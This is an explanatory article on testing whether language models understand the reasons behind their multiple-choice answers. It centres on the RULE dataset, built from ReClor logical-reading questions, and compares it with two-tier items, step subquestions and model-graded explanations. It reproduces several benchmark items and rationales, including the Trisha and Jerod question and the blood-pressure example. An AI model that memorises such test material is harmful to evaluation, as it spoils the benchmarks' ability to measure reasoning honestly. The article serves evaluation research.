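# Testing whether language models understand the reasons behind correct answers by splitting multiple-choice questions into subquestions about rationales

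## What the test asks, and why a correct answer is not enough

Splitting a multiple-choice question into subquestions about rationales tests whether a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) understands the reasons behind its answers. The test starts with an ordinary multiple-choice question, the main question. For each option, someone writes a rationale, a sentence saying why that option is right or wrong. Each rationale becomes the correct answer to a new multiple-choice question, a subquestion, which the model also has to answer. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) presents a dataset of this kind called RULE, with 943 main questions and 3,003 subquestions. The models tested are now several generations old, and RULE is mostly of interest for its design.

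### Reasoning, guessing and cues

In ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), from a college of veterinary specialists, a multiple-choice question has a "stem", which sets out the problem, a "lead line", which is the question itself, and a list of options. One option is correct, and the others are called distractors. In a reading test, a passage serves as the stem. Under the guidelines, distractors should look correct to people who know less, so that only candidates with the required knowledge get the question right.

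Real questions fall short of that ideal, partly because anyone can guess. With four options and one correct answer, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, which is the chance rate. Guessing also raises the scores of test-takers who know some of the material. A model that works out 60 questions in 100 and guesses the other 40 will get about ten of those right and score about 70%. A model that can rule out only two distractors has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

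A model can score above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing the subject, by favoring one answer position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four answer options, but not the questions, from a Ukrainian examination for judges. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 29.2%, but it answered A on 92% of the items. A was correct slightly more often than the other options, so that habit alone accounted for 28.7%.

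A test-taker can also get to the right answer through a cue in the wording. The American College of Surgeons warns question writers about several cues that help "testwise" students: a distractor that does not fit the grammar of the stem, words like "always" and "never", or a correct answer that is longer and more specific than the rest. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone who never sees the question could pick the soda can because it is the only drink on the list. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it lets a model answer correctly without the ability the question is meant to test. Someone else might notice that the other three items do not degrade, work out that the question is probably about recycling, and pick the soda can for that reason. This person reaches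 the same answer by using some of the knowledge the question is meant to test.

Success without the question is a warning sign, but finding its cause takes more work. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed twelve models only the answer options, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The researchers read samples of the models' written reasoning and found some shallow tricks (one model favored 1.5 as the "messiest" number in the list) and a good deal of sensible inference. When a model guessed the missing science question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time.

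Newer models can still answer many multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Ovcharov removed the examination items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer with the question hidden, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 items correctly without seeing the questions. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "various everyday transactions", a phrase that does not occur in the relevant article of the Civil Code. A reader who knows the code can recognize the genuine phrase without seeing the question.

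Models' written reasoning on complete questions provides further evidence. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports on 10,734 pieces of such reasoning from three small models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct final answers came with reasoning that fell below the paper's threshold for soundness. Counting correct answers alone would not have revealed this. However, the models are small, and the one with the worst figure may simply write more, which leaves more room for mistakes. A flaw in the written reasoning also does not prove that the model reached its answer that way.

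### Logical reading questions and ReClor

RULE uses passage-based logical reading questions. Each one presents a short argument in everyday language and requires the reader to identify what it assumes, where it goes wrong, or what evidence would weaken it. The best-known examples come from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. According to *Logical Reasoning*, a page by the test's maker, LSAC, candidates don't need technical terms such as "syllogism", but they need a university-level grasp of ideas like premise and conclusion. Kawabata and Sugawara call this skill critical reasoning, meaning logical reasoning that is not tied to formal logic.

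Under the directions in LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 1*, more than one option could conceivably answer a question, and the candidate has to choose the best one. A distractor may therefore be a worse answer without being false, and the reason for rejecting it may depend on what the question asked.

The main questions in RULE come from *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 6,138 such questions. About 91% of them appeared in real sittings of the LSAT or the GMAT, the equivalent test for business schools, and the rest come from practice exams. To stay within fair use of copyrighted material, the researchers shuffled the five original options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four. The passages average about 74 words, and nearly every sentence in them matters. Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,000 questions in their test set into 17 types. Finding a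 flaw in an argument is the most common, at 11.7%, while questions about what two speakers disagree on make up 3%.

Although experts wrote these questions, the answer options contain cues to which one is correct. Yu and colleagues trained five language models of the time on the options alone, without the passage or the question. They trained each model four times from different random starting points and counted the test questions it got right every time. Random guessing would get all four right on 0.25⁴ of the questions, or 0.39%, which is about four in 1,000. Each model did so on between 200 and 245 questions, and at least one model did so on 440. It is only partly clear which cues the models used. Correct options are slightly longer than wrong ones, averaging 23.06 words or word pieces against 21.82. Some words also appear more often in correct options than chance would predict. Of the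 23 options in the training set that contain "motive", about 65% are correct, where 25% would be normal. Neither cue would help a model much by itself, so the models were presumably combining many weak ones.

Researchers still use ReClor. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes it among its tests of reasoning but has to leave the field for explanations blank, because ReClor records only which option is correct, without the reasons that RULE supplies.

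### A worked example: Trisha and Jerod

In the passage for one RULE question, two speakers disagree about family life. Trisha thinks families today are getting worse at raising children and at giving adults a stable life, and she wants a return to the traditional values of commitment and responsibility. Jerod would rather leave families as they are. He grants that they may be less stable than they once were, but he thinks most people do not mind, and he finds the criticism exaggerated and harmful.

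The main question is what they disagree about. Is it whether the institution of the family is

- valued by most people,
- changing over time,
- adequate as it is, or
- no longer traditional?

The answer has to be a claim that one speaker accepts and the other rejects. "Adequate as it is" fits, because Jerod thinks the family is good enough and Trisha thinks it needs to change. 7Sage, an LSAT preparation company, explains in its *LSAT 103* commentary why the other options are wrong. Neither speaker gives a view on whether most people value the family. Trisha believes that families are changing, and Jerod does not deny it. Both contrast today's families with traditional ones, so they agree that the family is no longer traditional. Another wrong option was that the family is not going to survive. People find this question easy, and 97% of the test-takers in 7Sage's data answered it correctly.

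A model could also pick the correct option just by matching Jerod's "good enough" with "adequate", which means nearly the same thing. It would not have considered Trisha's opinion, but it would score the same as a careful reader.

The subquestions go after the part that such a model would have skipped. A selective subquestion asks why the correct option is correct. Here it asks, roughly, where the disagreement over whether the family is adequate comes from. An eliminative subquestion asks why an incorrect option is incorrect. The one for "no longer traditional" asks what evidence there is that this is not what Trisha and Jerod disagree about. Both subquestions have the same four options, in different orders. In paraphrase:

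- The argument does not mention how much people value the family.
- Trisha holds that things were better with traditional families and Jerod holds that they are good now, so the dispute is about how good things are at present.
- Trisha and Jerod both accept that families are no longer traditional, so the argument is not about that.
- None of the above.

The correct answer to the selective subquestion is the rationale that contrasts Trisha's view of the past with Jerod's view of the present. For the eliminative subquestion it is the rationale that the two speakers agree. Each of these sentences is a fair account of the passage, so a model cannot succeed by looking for a true statement. It has to find the one that explains the option named in the subquestion. ("None of the above" stands in for a rationale that did not survive checking when Kawabata and Sugawara built the dataset.)

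Experienced readers can reject the same option for different reasons, however. Blake, in *LSAT 103*, another commentary for LSAT candidates, agrees that "adequate as it is" is correct, but he rejects "no longer traditional" because Jerod never says whether he thinks families are still traditional. That is enough to dismiss the option, since two people cannot be shown to disagree about something one of them hasn't addressed. But his reason conflicts with RULE's rationale, which is that Jerod agrees with Trisha. A reader who held strictly to Blake's view might well answer the eliminative subquestion with "none of the above". RULE would mark that answer wrong, even though the reader had a good reason for rejecting the option.

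### The hypothesis, and the conditions of the test

Kawabata and Sugawara hypothesize that a model that understands the rationale behind the correct answer should do about as well on the subquestions as on the main questions. Both kinds of question are multiple-choice with four options, so the chance rate is 25%, and both normally come with the passage. Because they share this format, an unfamiliar format could not explain much worse performance on the subquestions, though the subquestions might still be harder for some other reason. Similar scores are informative only if they are well above chance, because a model that guesses every time will also do equally well on both.

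How a model takes the test also matters, and four terms describe the usual methods. In a zero-shot test, the model receives an instruction and the question, with no solved examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt also contains a few solved examples; Kawabata and Sugawara mostly used five from ReClor. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through additional training on a particular kind of material, in this case ReClor questions that are not in RULE. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering.

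A model fine-tuned on several thousand ReClor questions can learn the cues in their options, such as the link between the word "motive" and correct answers. A high score on the main questions is therefore harder to interpret after fine-tuning than in a zero-shot test, where the model hasn't practiced on these questions unless they were in its pretraining data. When RULE came out in 2023, researchers generally had to prompt models to use chain of thought, as Kawabata and Sugawara did. By 2025, developers were often training models to reason before every response, as Balepur and colleagues noted that year.

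## Choosing how to ask for the reason

To find out why a model chose its answer, a test designer can have it write an explanation or pick from a list of reasons. With a list, the designer can ask one question about the reason for the answer, a question about each step of the reasoning, or a question about each option, as in RULE. These formats catch different mistakes and take very different amounts of work.

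### One reason after the answer

The simplest format comes from science teaching. A two-tier item starts with a question about the subject and follows it with a list of possible reasons for the answer. Treagust, in *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, reviews tests of this kind going back to the 1980s and gives an example for chemistry students aged 14 to 16. Students first decide whether it is true that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can line the walls of furnaces because it resists heat. They then choose a reason:

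- Its lattice is like that of silicon.
- Strong covalent bonds hold the magnesium and oxygen atoms together.
- The forces between its molecules are weak.
- Strong ionic forces act between the magnesium and oxide ions in the lattice.

The statement is true, and the last reason is correct. A student who guesses has a 50% chance of getting the true-or-false part right but only a 12.5% chance of getting both parts right.

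Item writers base the wrong reasons on students' own mistakes, which they find through interviews, written explanations or earlier research, so a wrong choice points to a particular misunderstanding. Treagust and three colleagues gave a 19-item chemistry test to 915 students and found 18 mistaken ideas, each held by at least 10% of them. About 26% thought that ionic compounds have strong bonds and do not decompose when heated. A student with that belief could still get the furnace item entirely right, so a correct reason does not rule out a related mistake.

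There are two usual ways to score such an item. Pair scoring, which Treagust uses, gives credit only if both the answer and the reason are right. Individual scoring gives credit for each part separately. Xiao, Han and colleagues point out that pair scoring filters out false successes but can hide students who partly understand. Individual scoring shows these students but also rewards guessing.

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) applies the format to computer vision. Its dataset, Visual Commonsense Reasoning, has 290,000 questions about 110,000 movie scenes. In a diner scene, the question is why one customer is pointing at another. The model has to work out that the customer is showing the server who ordered the pancakes. It chooses one of four answers and then, if the answer is right, one of four rationales. The main score counts only the questions where both choices are correct, so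 the chance rate is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. The dataset uses multiple choice for the rationales because the automatic measures of the time often scored wrong machine-written text higher than correct human-written text.

People scored 91.0% on the answers, 93.0% on the rationales and 85.0% on both together. The researchers' own model scored 65.1%, 67.3% and 44.0%. Its joint score is almost exactly the product of its two separate scores (43.8%), so it was hardly any more likely to get the rationale right when it got the answer right.

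The rationales were also a weak test of whether a model had understood the scene. A language model that was not given the image chose the correct rationale 64.5% of the time, nearly as often as the model that was. This part of the test gives a model the question and the correct answer, so the model could presumably choose a rationale whose wording fitted them. The same could happen in any test that reveals the answer before asking for the reason.

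### One subquestion for each step

Some questions require several facts in sequence, and a designer can turn each step into a subquestion. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) did this in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...* for HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article. One question is when Guns N' Roses did a promo for a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The movie is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. A system answered 1999, but when the researchers asked it to name the movie, it answered *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film described in the articles it was given.

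A program made the subquestions by splitting each question in two and looking for the name that linked the two articles. An annotator then corrected the results and threw out questions that did not need both steps, which left 1,000 examples. The test covered three leading systems of the time. Each example has a whole question and two subquestions, so there are eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of examples with each pattern.

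| Whole question | First step | Second step | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| right | right | wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| right | wrong | right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| wrong | right | right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 17.0 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
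| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16.5 | 11.9 | 14.8 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly (the sum of its top four rows). On 35.1% of all questions, it got the whole question right but failed at least one step. It therefore failed at least one step on 60.4% of the questions it answered correctly (35.1 / 58.1). The rates for DecompRC and CogQA are 50.4% and 49.8%.

Strict marking accounts for some of these failures. Answers had to match the key exactly, so a system got no credit for "1986 to 2013" if the key had "from 1986 to 2013". Tang and colleagues also tried a looser rule that accepted answers sharing most of their words with the key. Under that rule, failure rates were between 38% and 49%.

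The most common failure is getting only the first step wrong, as in the Schwarzenegger example. Tang and colleagues noticed that the words near the answer in the article often resembled those in the second subquestion. A system could look for "Guns N' Roses" and find 1999 nearby without identifying the movie.

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues found a similar problem with questions about images in *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020). In their example, a model answers correctly that a banana is ripe enough to eat, but when asked whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow, it answers green. The researchers collected 238,000 subquestions about what is visible in the images. When models got the main question right, they got the corresponding subquestion wrong 28.14% of the time.

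A failed step counts against a model only if the main question depends on that step. Selvaraju and colleagues thought this was too hard to check, because someone would have to think of every way to answer the main question. They checked instead whether the subquestions were enough to answer it. Workers saw the subquestions and their answers but not the image. For 89.3% of the main questions, at least two out of three workers answered correctly, compared with 52% when they saw neither the image nor the subquestions. The subquestions were therefore usually enough to answer the main question, though there may be other ways to answer it.

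Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, dealt with this problem more directly. They discarded every question that the models in the study could answer with one of the necessary documents missing. They then translated the remaining questions and documents from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and tested Google's Gemma 3 27B. With everything in English, the model failed at least one step on about 12% of the questions it got right. That is far below the rates from 2020, but the studies used different questions, so the difference is not a clean measure of progress. The model did worse when the documents were in a mix of languages. On questions in Chinese, 33% of its correct answers came with a failure on the first step alone.

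A model that fails a subquestion may still have used that step to reach its answer. Meng and colleagues removed words from each document and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the correct answer. In most cases where the model failed the first subquestion, the document for that step mattered more to the final answer than it did in cases where the model got everything right. The model was apparently using information that it could not produce when asked directly. It did not use that information reliably, since adding other documents on similar topics made its performance drop sharply. Still, the word-removal result weakens Tang and colleagues' conclusion that systems that fail subquestions reach their answers without going through the steps.

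A model can also get both steps right and the whole question wrong. In the 2020 results, this happened on 3.0% to 4.9% of the examples, or roughly 8% to 12% of the questions that the systems got wrong. For Gemma, such cases made up as much as 18% of wrong answers, on Chinese questions with Chinese documents. The model had both facts but did not combine them. When Meng and colleagues asked it the subquestions one at a time and then showed it its own answers, its average score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 7.16% to 39.77% on these questions. A test made up only of steps would miss this failure, so the test has to include the whole question too.

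Subquestions can also test the perception and knowledge needed to answer a question, without following a fixed chain. *MMEvalPro* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds two subquestions to each of 2,138 multiple-choice questions about images, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge required. Its main score, Genuine Accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model gets all three right.

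GPT-4o scored 64.71% on the original questions with the images and 52.97% without them, so the original questions were a poor test of whether it could use an image. On Genuine Accuracy, which requires three right answers instead of one, it scored 30.06% with the images and 8.07% without. Requiring more right answers lowers any score, but graduate students dropped only about ten points, from 72.74% to 62.89%, while GPT-4o with images dropped nearly 35.

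This gain took a lot of labor, with at least three annotators working on each set of questions and two independent checkers reviewing it. The results can also be puzzling. GPT-4o solved one geometry problem by writing out a formula for an angle, but did not choose the same formula when it was an option in the accompanying knowledge question.

### One subquestion for each option

The steps in an argument about family life are harder to identify than those in a question about a movie. Kawabata and Sugawara note that the reasoning behind a logical reading question can have several steps, which different people would divide more or less finely. Writing out all of the reasoning from scratch would be difficult, and the resulting explanations would be hard to compare.

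The answer options offer a ready-made way to divide the work, since the writer can explain them one at a time.

Other researchers had tested models' reasoning on ReClor questions by having them generate graphs of the logical relations between sentences. A model might do badly on that task because it is bad at making graphs. RULE avoids this problem by providing options, so that the subquestions are multiple choice like the main questions. The subquestions for one main question share the same options, so a model that always picks the most detailed rationale, or the one closest to the passage, will usually get only one subquestion right.

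In *The Justification Effect on Two-Tier Multiple-Choice Exams*, Frank-Bolton, Lawson and colleagues built a similar test for programming students. One question asks which of three lines of code prints "Hello, my name is Rose." Students also have to choose why each of the other two lines fails. One is missing the letter f that tells Python to fill in the names, and the other adds unnecessary spaces. Students choose from a shared list of eight entries, including three plausible reasons that fit neither line, "I don't know" and "other". The extra entries make it harder to find the right reason by elimination than if every reason listed applied to one of the lines.

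Writing a question of this kind took 10 to 15 minutes. In the earlier trials, students wrote their justifications, and grading took about five minutes per student. When they chose from a list instead, grading was instantaneous.

Across four exams in the programming course, an average of 31% of the correct answers came without full marks for the justifications. The figure was between 23% and 26% in three of the exams and 52% in the other. The researchers think the students had stopped taking that exam seriously because they already knew they would pass the course.

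A designer learns less about the nature of a mistake from RULE than from these classroom tests, whose wrong reasons are based on misunderstandings that students are known to have. A wrong reason in RULE is normally the right reason for a different option, so choosing it shows that the model mixed up two rationales but not what it misunderstood. The format also does not show how the model got from the passage to a rationale.

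### Reasons in the model's own words

A model that writes its own explanation gets no hints from a list of reasons, and it can give a reason that the designer did not think of. Chu, Chandrasegaran and Treagust (2018), in *Comparing two types of diagnostic items to evaluate understanding*, tested how much difference the list makes to students. They gave the same 18 questions about heat and temperature to two groups of 13- and 14-year-olds in Singapore. One group of 173 wrote reasons for their answers, and the other, of 143, chose reasons from a list.

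On seven of the questions, significantly more students got both the answer and the reason right when they had a list. The writers did better on two questions, and the remaining nine showed no clear difference. The gap was widest on the questions about boiling, where 0% to 2% of the writers succeeded, compared with 10% to 25% of the students with a list. About a quarter of the written reasons for these questions were unusable because they were irrelevant or just repeated the question.

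The list may have given away some of the answers as well as the reasons. On a question about boiling point and pressure, 52% of the students with a list got the answer right, compared with 24% of those who wrote their own reasons. The two groups had similar exam results, but they were existing classes and may have differed in other ways.

Writers did better on two questions, but on one of them this may be simply because Chu and colleagues graded writers more leniently. The question was about the temperature of a popsicle and its wooden stick after a day in the freezer. The two are at the same temperature because they have reached thermal equilibrium, meaning that no more heat passes between them. None of the writers gave this full explanation, but 11% of them got credit, presumably for incomplete versions such as that both had been in the freezer equally long. Only 5% of the students who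 chose from a list succeeded.

Language models usually produce too many explanations for people to read, so researchers often have another model grade them. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) did this in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. Llama 2 7B, a small model, got 59% of the answers right. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid for only 19% of those correct answers.

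Guessing probably explains much of the gap. A model that knew the answer to 18% of yes-or-no questions and guessed the rest would also score 59%, and about 70% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. GPT-4's judgments were also imperfect. On 100 rationales, they agreed with the researchers' judgments at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The kind of question also matters. The three small models in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* had flawed reasoning behind 51.4% of their correct answers to school science questions and 67.9% of those on HotpotQA.

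In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2025) grade a written rationale by the answers it leads to, without judging the text itself. In their method, CREST, a model writes 16 rationales for a question, each leading to an answer. It then uses each rationale to decide, for each option separately, whether that option is correct. The best rationales lead to the right answer and to the right verdict on every option. The researchers train the model on rationales that score well, then train it further to prefer better rationales over worse ones.

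On ReClor, Llama 3 8B reached 69.5% with CREST, compared with 64.4% when it was trained on every rationale that led to the right answer, so the follow-up questions do seem to help. Filtering out bad rationales accounts for 1.7 points of the gain, and the rest came with the preference training. Training on the correct answers alone, with no rationales, gave 77.4%, which may be partly because it is an efficient way to learn the cues in ReClor's options. A rationale that clearly names the right option could also pass all of CREST's checks even if its argument is bad.

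Model graders do well on some tasks. In *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, a model agreed with the majority of the experts on 89.41% of written answers, while the experts agreed with each other on 90.92%. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) reports 92% accuracy for a model that checked whether explanations of jokes covered the essential elements. The grader was somewhat lenient, passing about 15% of the explanations that experts had failed and failing 6.5% of those that experts had passed.

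Both of those tasks needed only a yes or no answer. Models have more trouble with finer judgments. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), they grade students' mathematical work, which requires deciding how serious each error is. No model matched the experts' marks more than 38% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other on 82% of the marks. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compares models with a legal expert on whether a rationale is enough to explain the outcome of a human rights case. Agreement with the expert was mostly only fair, and the models often disagreed with each other about the same document. The sample had 30 documents, so these results are rough.

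For the hardest problems, expert readers still find things that automatic grading misses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs examined 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They judged that 35.2% of all the solutions, and 45.9% of those in mathematics, relied on shortcuts. Adjusting the automatic results to match the experts' judgments raised all of the paper's estimates.

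Graders often work from a reference solution, which brings its own problems. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), on a graduate economics exam, a model grader sees the correct answer and a worked solution. It decides whether the response

- has the correct final answer,
- contains an explanation,
- follows a path equivalent to the worked solution, and
- supports its final answer with the reasoning shown.

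Two graders agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 97.6% of the responses they both graded, but judging the final answer is probably the easiest of the four decisions. A sound argument that takes a different approach from the worked solution could lose a mark.

The reference answer may also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would be marked wrong however well it reasoned.

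A designer can also combine written reasons with options. *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to choose which of four maneuvers a spacecraft probably made and explain why they excluded the others. Across the benchmark's questions about intent, Qwen3 32B was the most accurate model, but GPT-OSS 20B got the highest marks for reasoning. The two scores evidently measure different things, though the model that graded the explanations may have responded partly to how they were written.

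### When each format suits

Asking for a single reason after the answer takes little effort and works well when one principle settles the question and the designer already knows the common mistakes, as is often the case in school science. It is less suitable when the answer depends mainly on ruling out the alternatives, because it doesn't test the reasons for rejecting them.

Subquestions about steps suit questions that depend on a definite chain of facts, all of them necessary. Designers should check that each fact is necessary by removing each piece of information in turn, as Meng and colleagues did. Otherwise, a model that gets a subquestion wrong may have reached the main answer by another valid route.

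Subquestions about options work best for questions like ReClor's, where several options are plausible and each wrong one has its own flaw. They would add little to an arithmetic problem in which the only reason to reject 14 may be that the answer is 12.

Written explanations are most useful when an answer can be reached in many valid ways, or when the designer does not yet know what mistakes to expect. Experts need to grade them, or at least grade a sample to check a model grader against. Collecting them can also be the first step in writing a multiple-choice test. Treagust's item writers had students explain their answers freely, then used the mistaken explanations as the wrong reasons. A designer could do the same with models' explanations, so that the wrong reasons are mistakes models actually make.

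## Collecting rationales and building the subquestions

To build RULE, Kawabata and Sugawara needed a reason for every option of every main question. They paid online workers to write the reasons and others to check them, and had a language model write the questions to go with them. They started with 1,200 main questions, with 4,800 options in total, and discarded unusable material.

### Choosing the main questions

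The 1,200 questions came from the 4,638 in ReClor's training set. Kawabata and Sugawara chose ReClor because it covers many types of reasoning, has enough questions, and has passages long enough to support a meaningful rationale. They say they passed over LogiQA, a set of 8,678 questions that Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) collected from China's civil service examination and had translated into English, because its passages are shorter. The published averages do not support this. LogiQA's passages average 76.87 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ReClor's average 73.6, so the lengths are similar, although the two teams may have counted tokens differently.

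A better reason to avoid LogiQA is that its questions test deduction, where a distractor is often wrong only because it doesn't follow from the premises. In one question, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. The correct option is that someone supervises a person who earns less. The three distractors are that Jack earns more than Mark, that David and Mark earn the same, and that someone supervises a person who earns more. All three are wrong because the passage doesn't give Mark's salary. Subquestions about these distractors would therefore have the same correct answer, and the method would not work. Distractors about the flaws in an argument are more likely to be wrong for different reasons.

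RULE's main questions come from ReClor's training set, so anyone who trains a model on that set and then tests it on RULE has to leave those questions out of the training data, as Kawabata and Sugawara did. ReClor's terms also limit its use to non-commercial research.

### Finding and instructing the writers

Kawabata and Sugawara recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Applicants had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and have at least 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of at least 98%. They first answered ten ReClor questions and needed at least eight correct answers to continue to a second test. In that test, they wrote a one-sentence rationale for each option of a single question, and Kawabata and Sugawara read the rationales. Fifty-seven people passed both tests, and about 50 of them wrote rationales for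 the dataset.

Writers could qualify with 80% of their answers correct, so they could still get one question in five wrong. To keep these errors out of the rationales, Kawabata and Sugawara marked each option as correct or incorrect before the writers began. Writers therefore never defended the wrong answer, though they sometimes had to justify a label they might not have chosen themselves.

Each rationale had to be a single sentence in the writer's own words. It had to make sense without the main question and include any reasoning or background knowledge the passage left unstated. Writers could not use phrases like "so this option is wrong", because in a subquestion about the correct option, such a phrase would let a model rule out the other rationales without understanding them.

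Kawabata and Sugawara revised the instructions while collecting rationales. Many ReClor questions ask which option, "if true", would strengthen or weaken an argument. In a note marked as an update, they told writers to consider what the option would do to the argument if it were true, not whether it is true. Presumably some writers had been rejecting options as false, even though an option's actual truth doesn't affect the answer to such a question.

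### Specificity and necessity

After some pilot studies, Kawabata and Sugawara settled on two requirements for a good rationale, specificity and necessity. Specificity means that the rationale fits only one option. Necessity means that if the rationale were false, a correct option would become incorrect, or vice versa. The instructions use the terms "particularity" and "essentiality" for these requirements.

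One passage in the instructions illustrates both. It reports that black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to have high blood pressure, and that the same is true of westernized black Africans compared with white Africans. Researchers suspect the cause is the salt in Western food interacting with genes adapted to places where salt was scarce. The question is which option best supports this hypothesis.

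The correct option is that the descendants of people from Senegal and Gambia, which have never been short of salt, do not usually have high blood pressure. A bad rationale is that Senegal and Gambia are African nations relevant to the study, which is too vague to explain why the option is correct. A good rationale, which fits only this option, is that these people had enough salt and do not have high blood pressure, suggesting that the condition is connected with a long-term lack of salt.

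One wrong option is that the Yoruba of West Africa, who have long lived far from sources of salt, do not have high blood pressure. The instructions call "Yoruba people are not Westernized" a bad rationale because it is not necessary. Even if the Yoruba were Westernized, their normal blood pressure would count against the hypothesis, so the option would still be wrong. The recommended rationale is that the Yoruba contradict the hypothesis because they have normal blood pressure despite a lack of salt.

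The recommended rationale also has a problem, because the hypothesis requires both causes together. If the Yoruba do not eat salty Western food, the hypothesis does not predict high blood pressure, and their normal readings do not contradict it. The rationale therefore works only if the Yoruba are westernized, which is irrelevant according to the instructions. If the people who designed the test could make this mistake, workers with seven to ten minutes for four rationales must have found necessity difficult too.

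Some options also have more than one thing wrong with them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a similar problem in explanations of rejected applications. A family applies for public housing, but its assets are over the limit and it already owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to disqualify it. An explanation that mentions only the assets is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be rejected again. Arunkumar V examined cases with at least two reasons for rejection under seven sets of rules. For six of the seven sets, removing any one reason would leave the decision unchanged in 95% to 100% of these cases.

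A distractor with two independent flaws would still be wrong if either were removed, so neither flaw alone is necessary. A strict reading of the requirement that rationales be necessary would reject every rationale that mentions only one of the flaws, including good ones. Nobody has measured how many exam distractors have several independent flaws.

### Matching each rationale to its option

Kawabata and Sugawara used a matching task to check whether each rationale was specific enough. A worker who had not written the rationale read it with the passage, the main question and the four options, then chose the option it seemed to support. A worker was likely to choose the wrong option if the rationale was too vague, and rationales matched to the wrong option were discarded. This left 3,828 of the 4,800 rationales, or 79.8%.

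An earlier version of the dataset, half the size, had a similar result, with 1,860 of 2,400 rationales (77.5%) passing. Kawabata and Sugawara describe it in a Japanese paper, *読解問題における論理推論の一貫性評価* (川畑 and 菅原, 2023). Their example of a rationale that should fail is "Because this is not mentioned in the passage", which could apply to several distractors at once.

Some vague rationales would have passed by luck. If all 972 rejected rationales were so vague that the workers could only guess, they would have guessed wrong three times out of four, so another 324 equally vague rationales would have passed, or 8.5% of those kept. The real number is probably different, since careless workers must also have rejected some good rationales.

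A bigger weakness of the check is that workers can match a rationale to its option by subject, without considering whether the rationale is a good one. This could happen in the example that Kawabata and Sugawara gave the workers. The town council of North Tarrytown wants to rename the town Sleepy Hollow, after the famous story, to attract tourists and bring residents immediate financial benefits. The question is what this argument assumes, and the rationale to match is that the town does not need to create tourist facilities to profit from the new name. Only one option mentions tourist facilities. Kawabata and Sugawara had also updated the instructions to advise writers to include some of the option's content in the rationale, which makes such matches easier. A rationale that only rewords its option will also pass.

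### What the missing check of necessity leaves open

Kawabata and Sugawara did not check necessity in the same way, because they thought it would be hard to assess. They judged it when selecting the writers and described it in the instructions. After that, a rationale could enter the dataset if it was about the right option, even if the option's correctness did not depend on it.

In place of a check, they studied what kinds of reasoning the rationales involve. They classified 100 randomly chosen subquestions in two ways. A rationale is direct if it states outright why the option is right or wrong, and indirect if it only provides a relevant fact. It is contextual if it relies on the passage, and external if it relies on common sense or social norms that the passage does not mention. Their examples of the four combinations are, in paraphrase:

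- **Direct and contextual:** Trisha and Jerod both accept that families are no longer traditional, so that is not what they are arguing about.
- **Direct and external:** A passage holds that a just government restricts people only when they directly threaten the health or property of others. One distractor is that such a government could censor magazines and movies that criticize it. The rationale is that these do not threaten anyone's health or property.
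- **Indirect and contextual:** A doctor argues that a therapy's possible effectiveness is not enough to justify using it. The rationale for choosing this as the main point is that the therapy is neither cheap nor simple, so its other costs matter.
- **Indirect and external:** A passage recommends more staff parties because companies with frequent social events have higher profits on average. One distractor, offered as a way to weaken this argument, is that the events leave employees less time for work. The rationale for rejecting it is that social events can reenergize employees, as a lunch break does.

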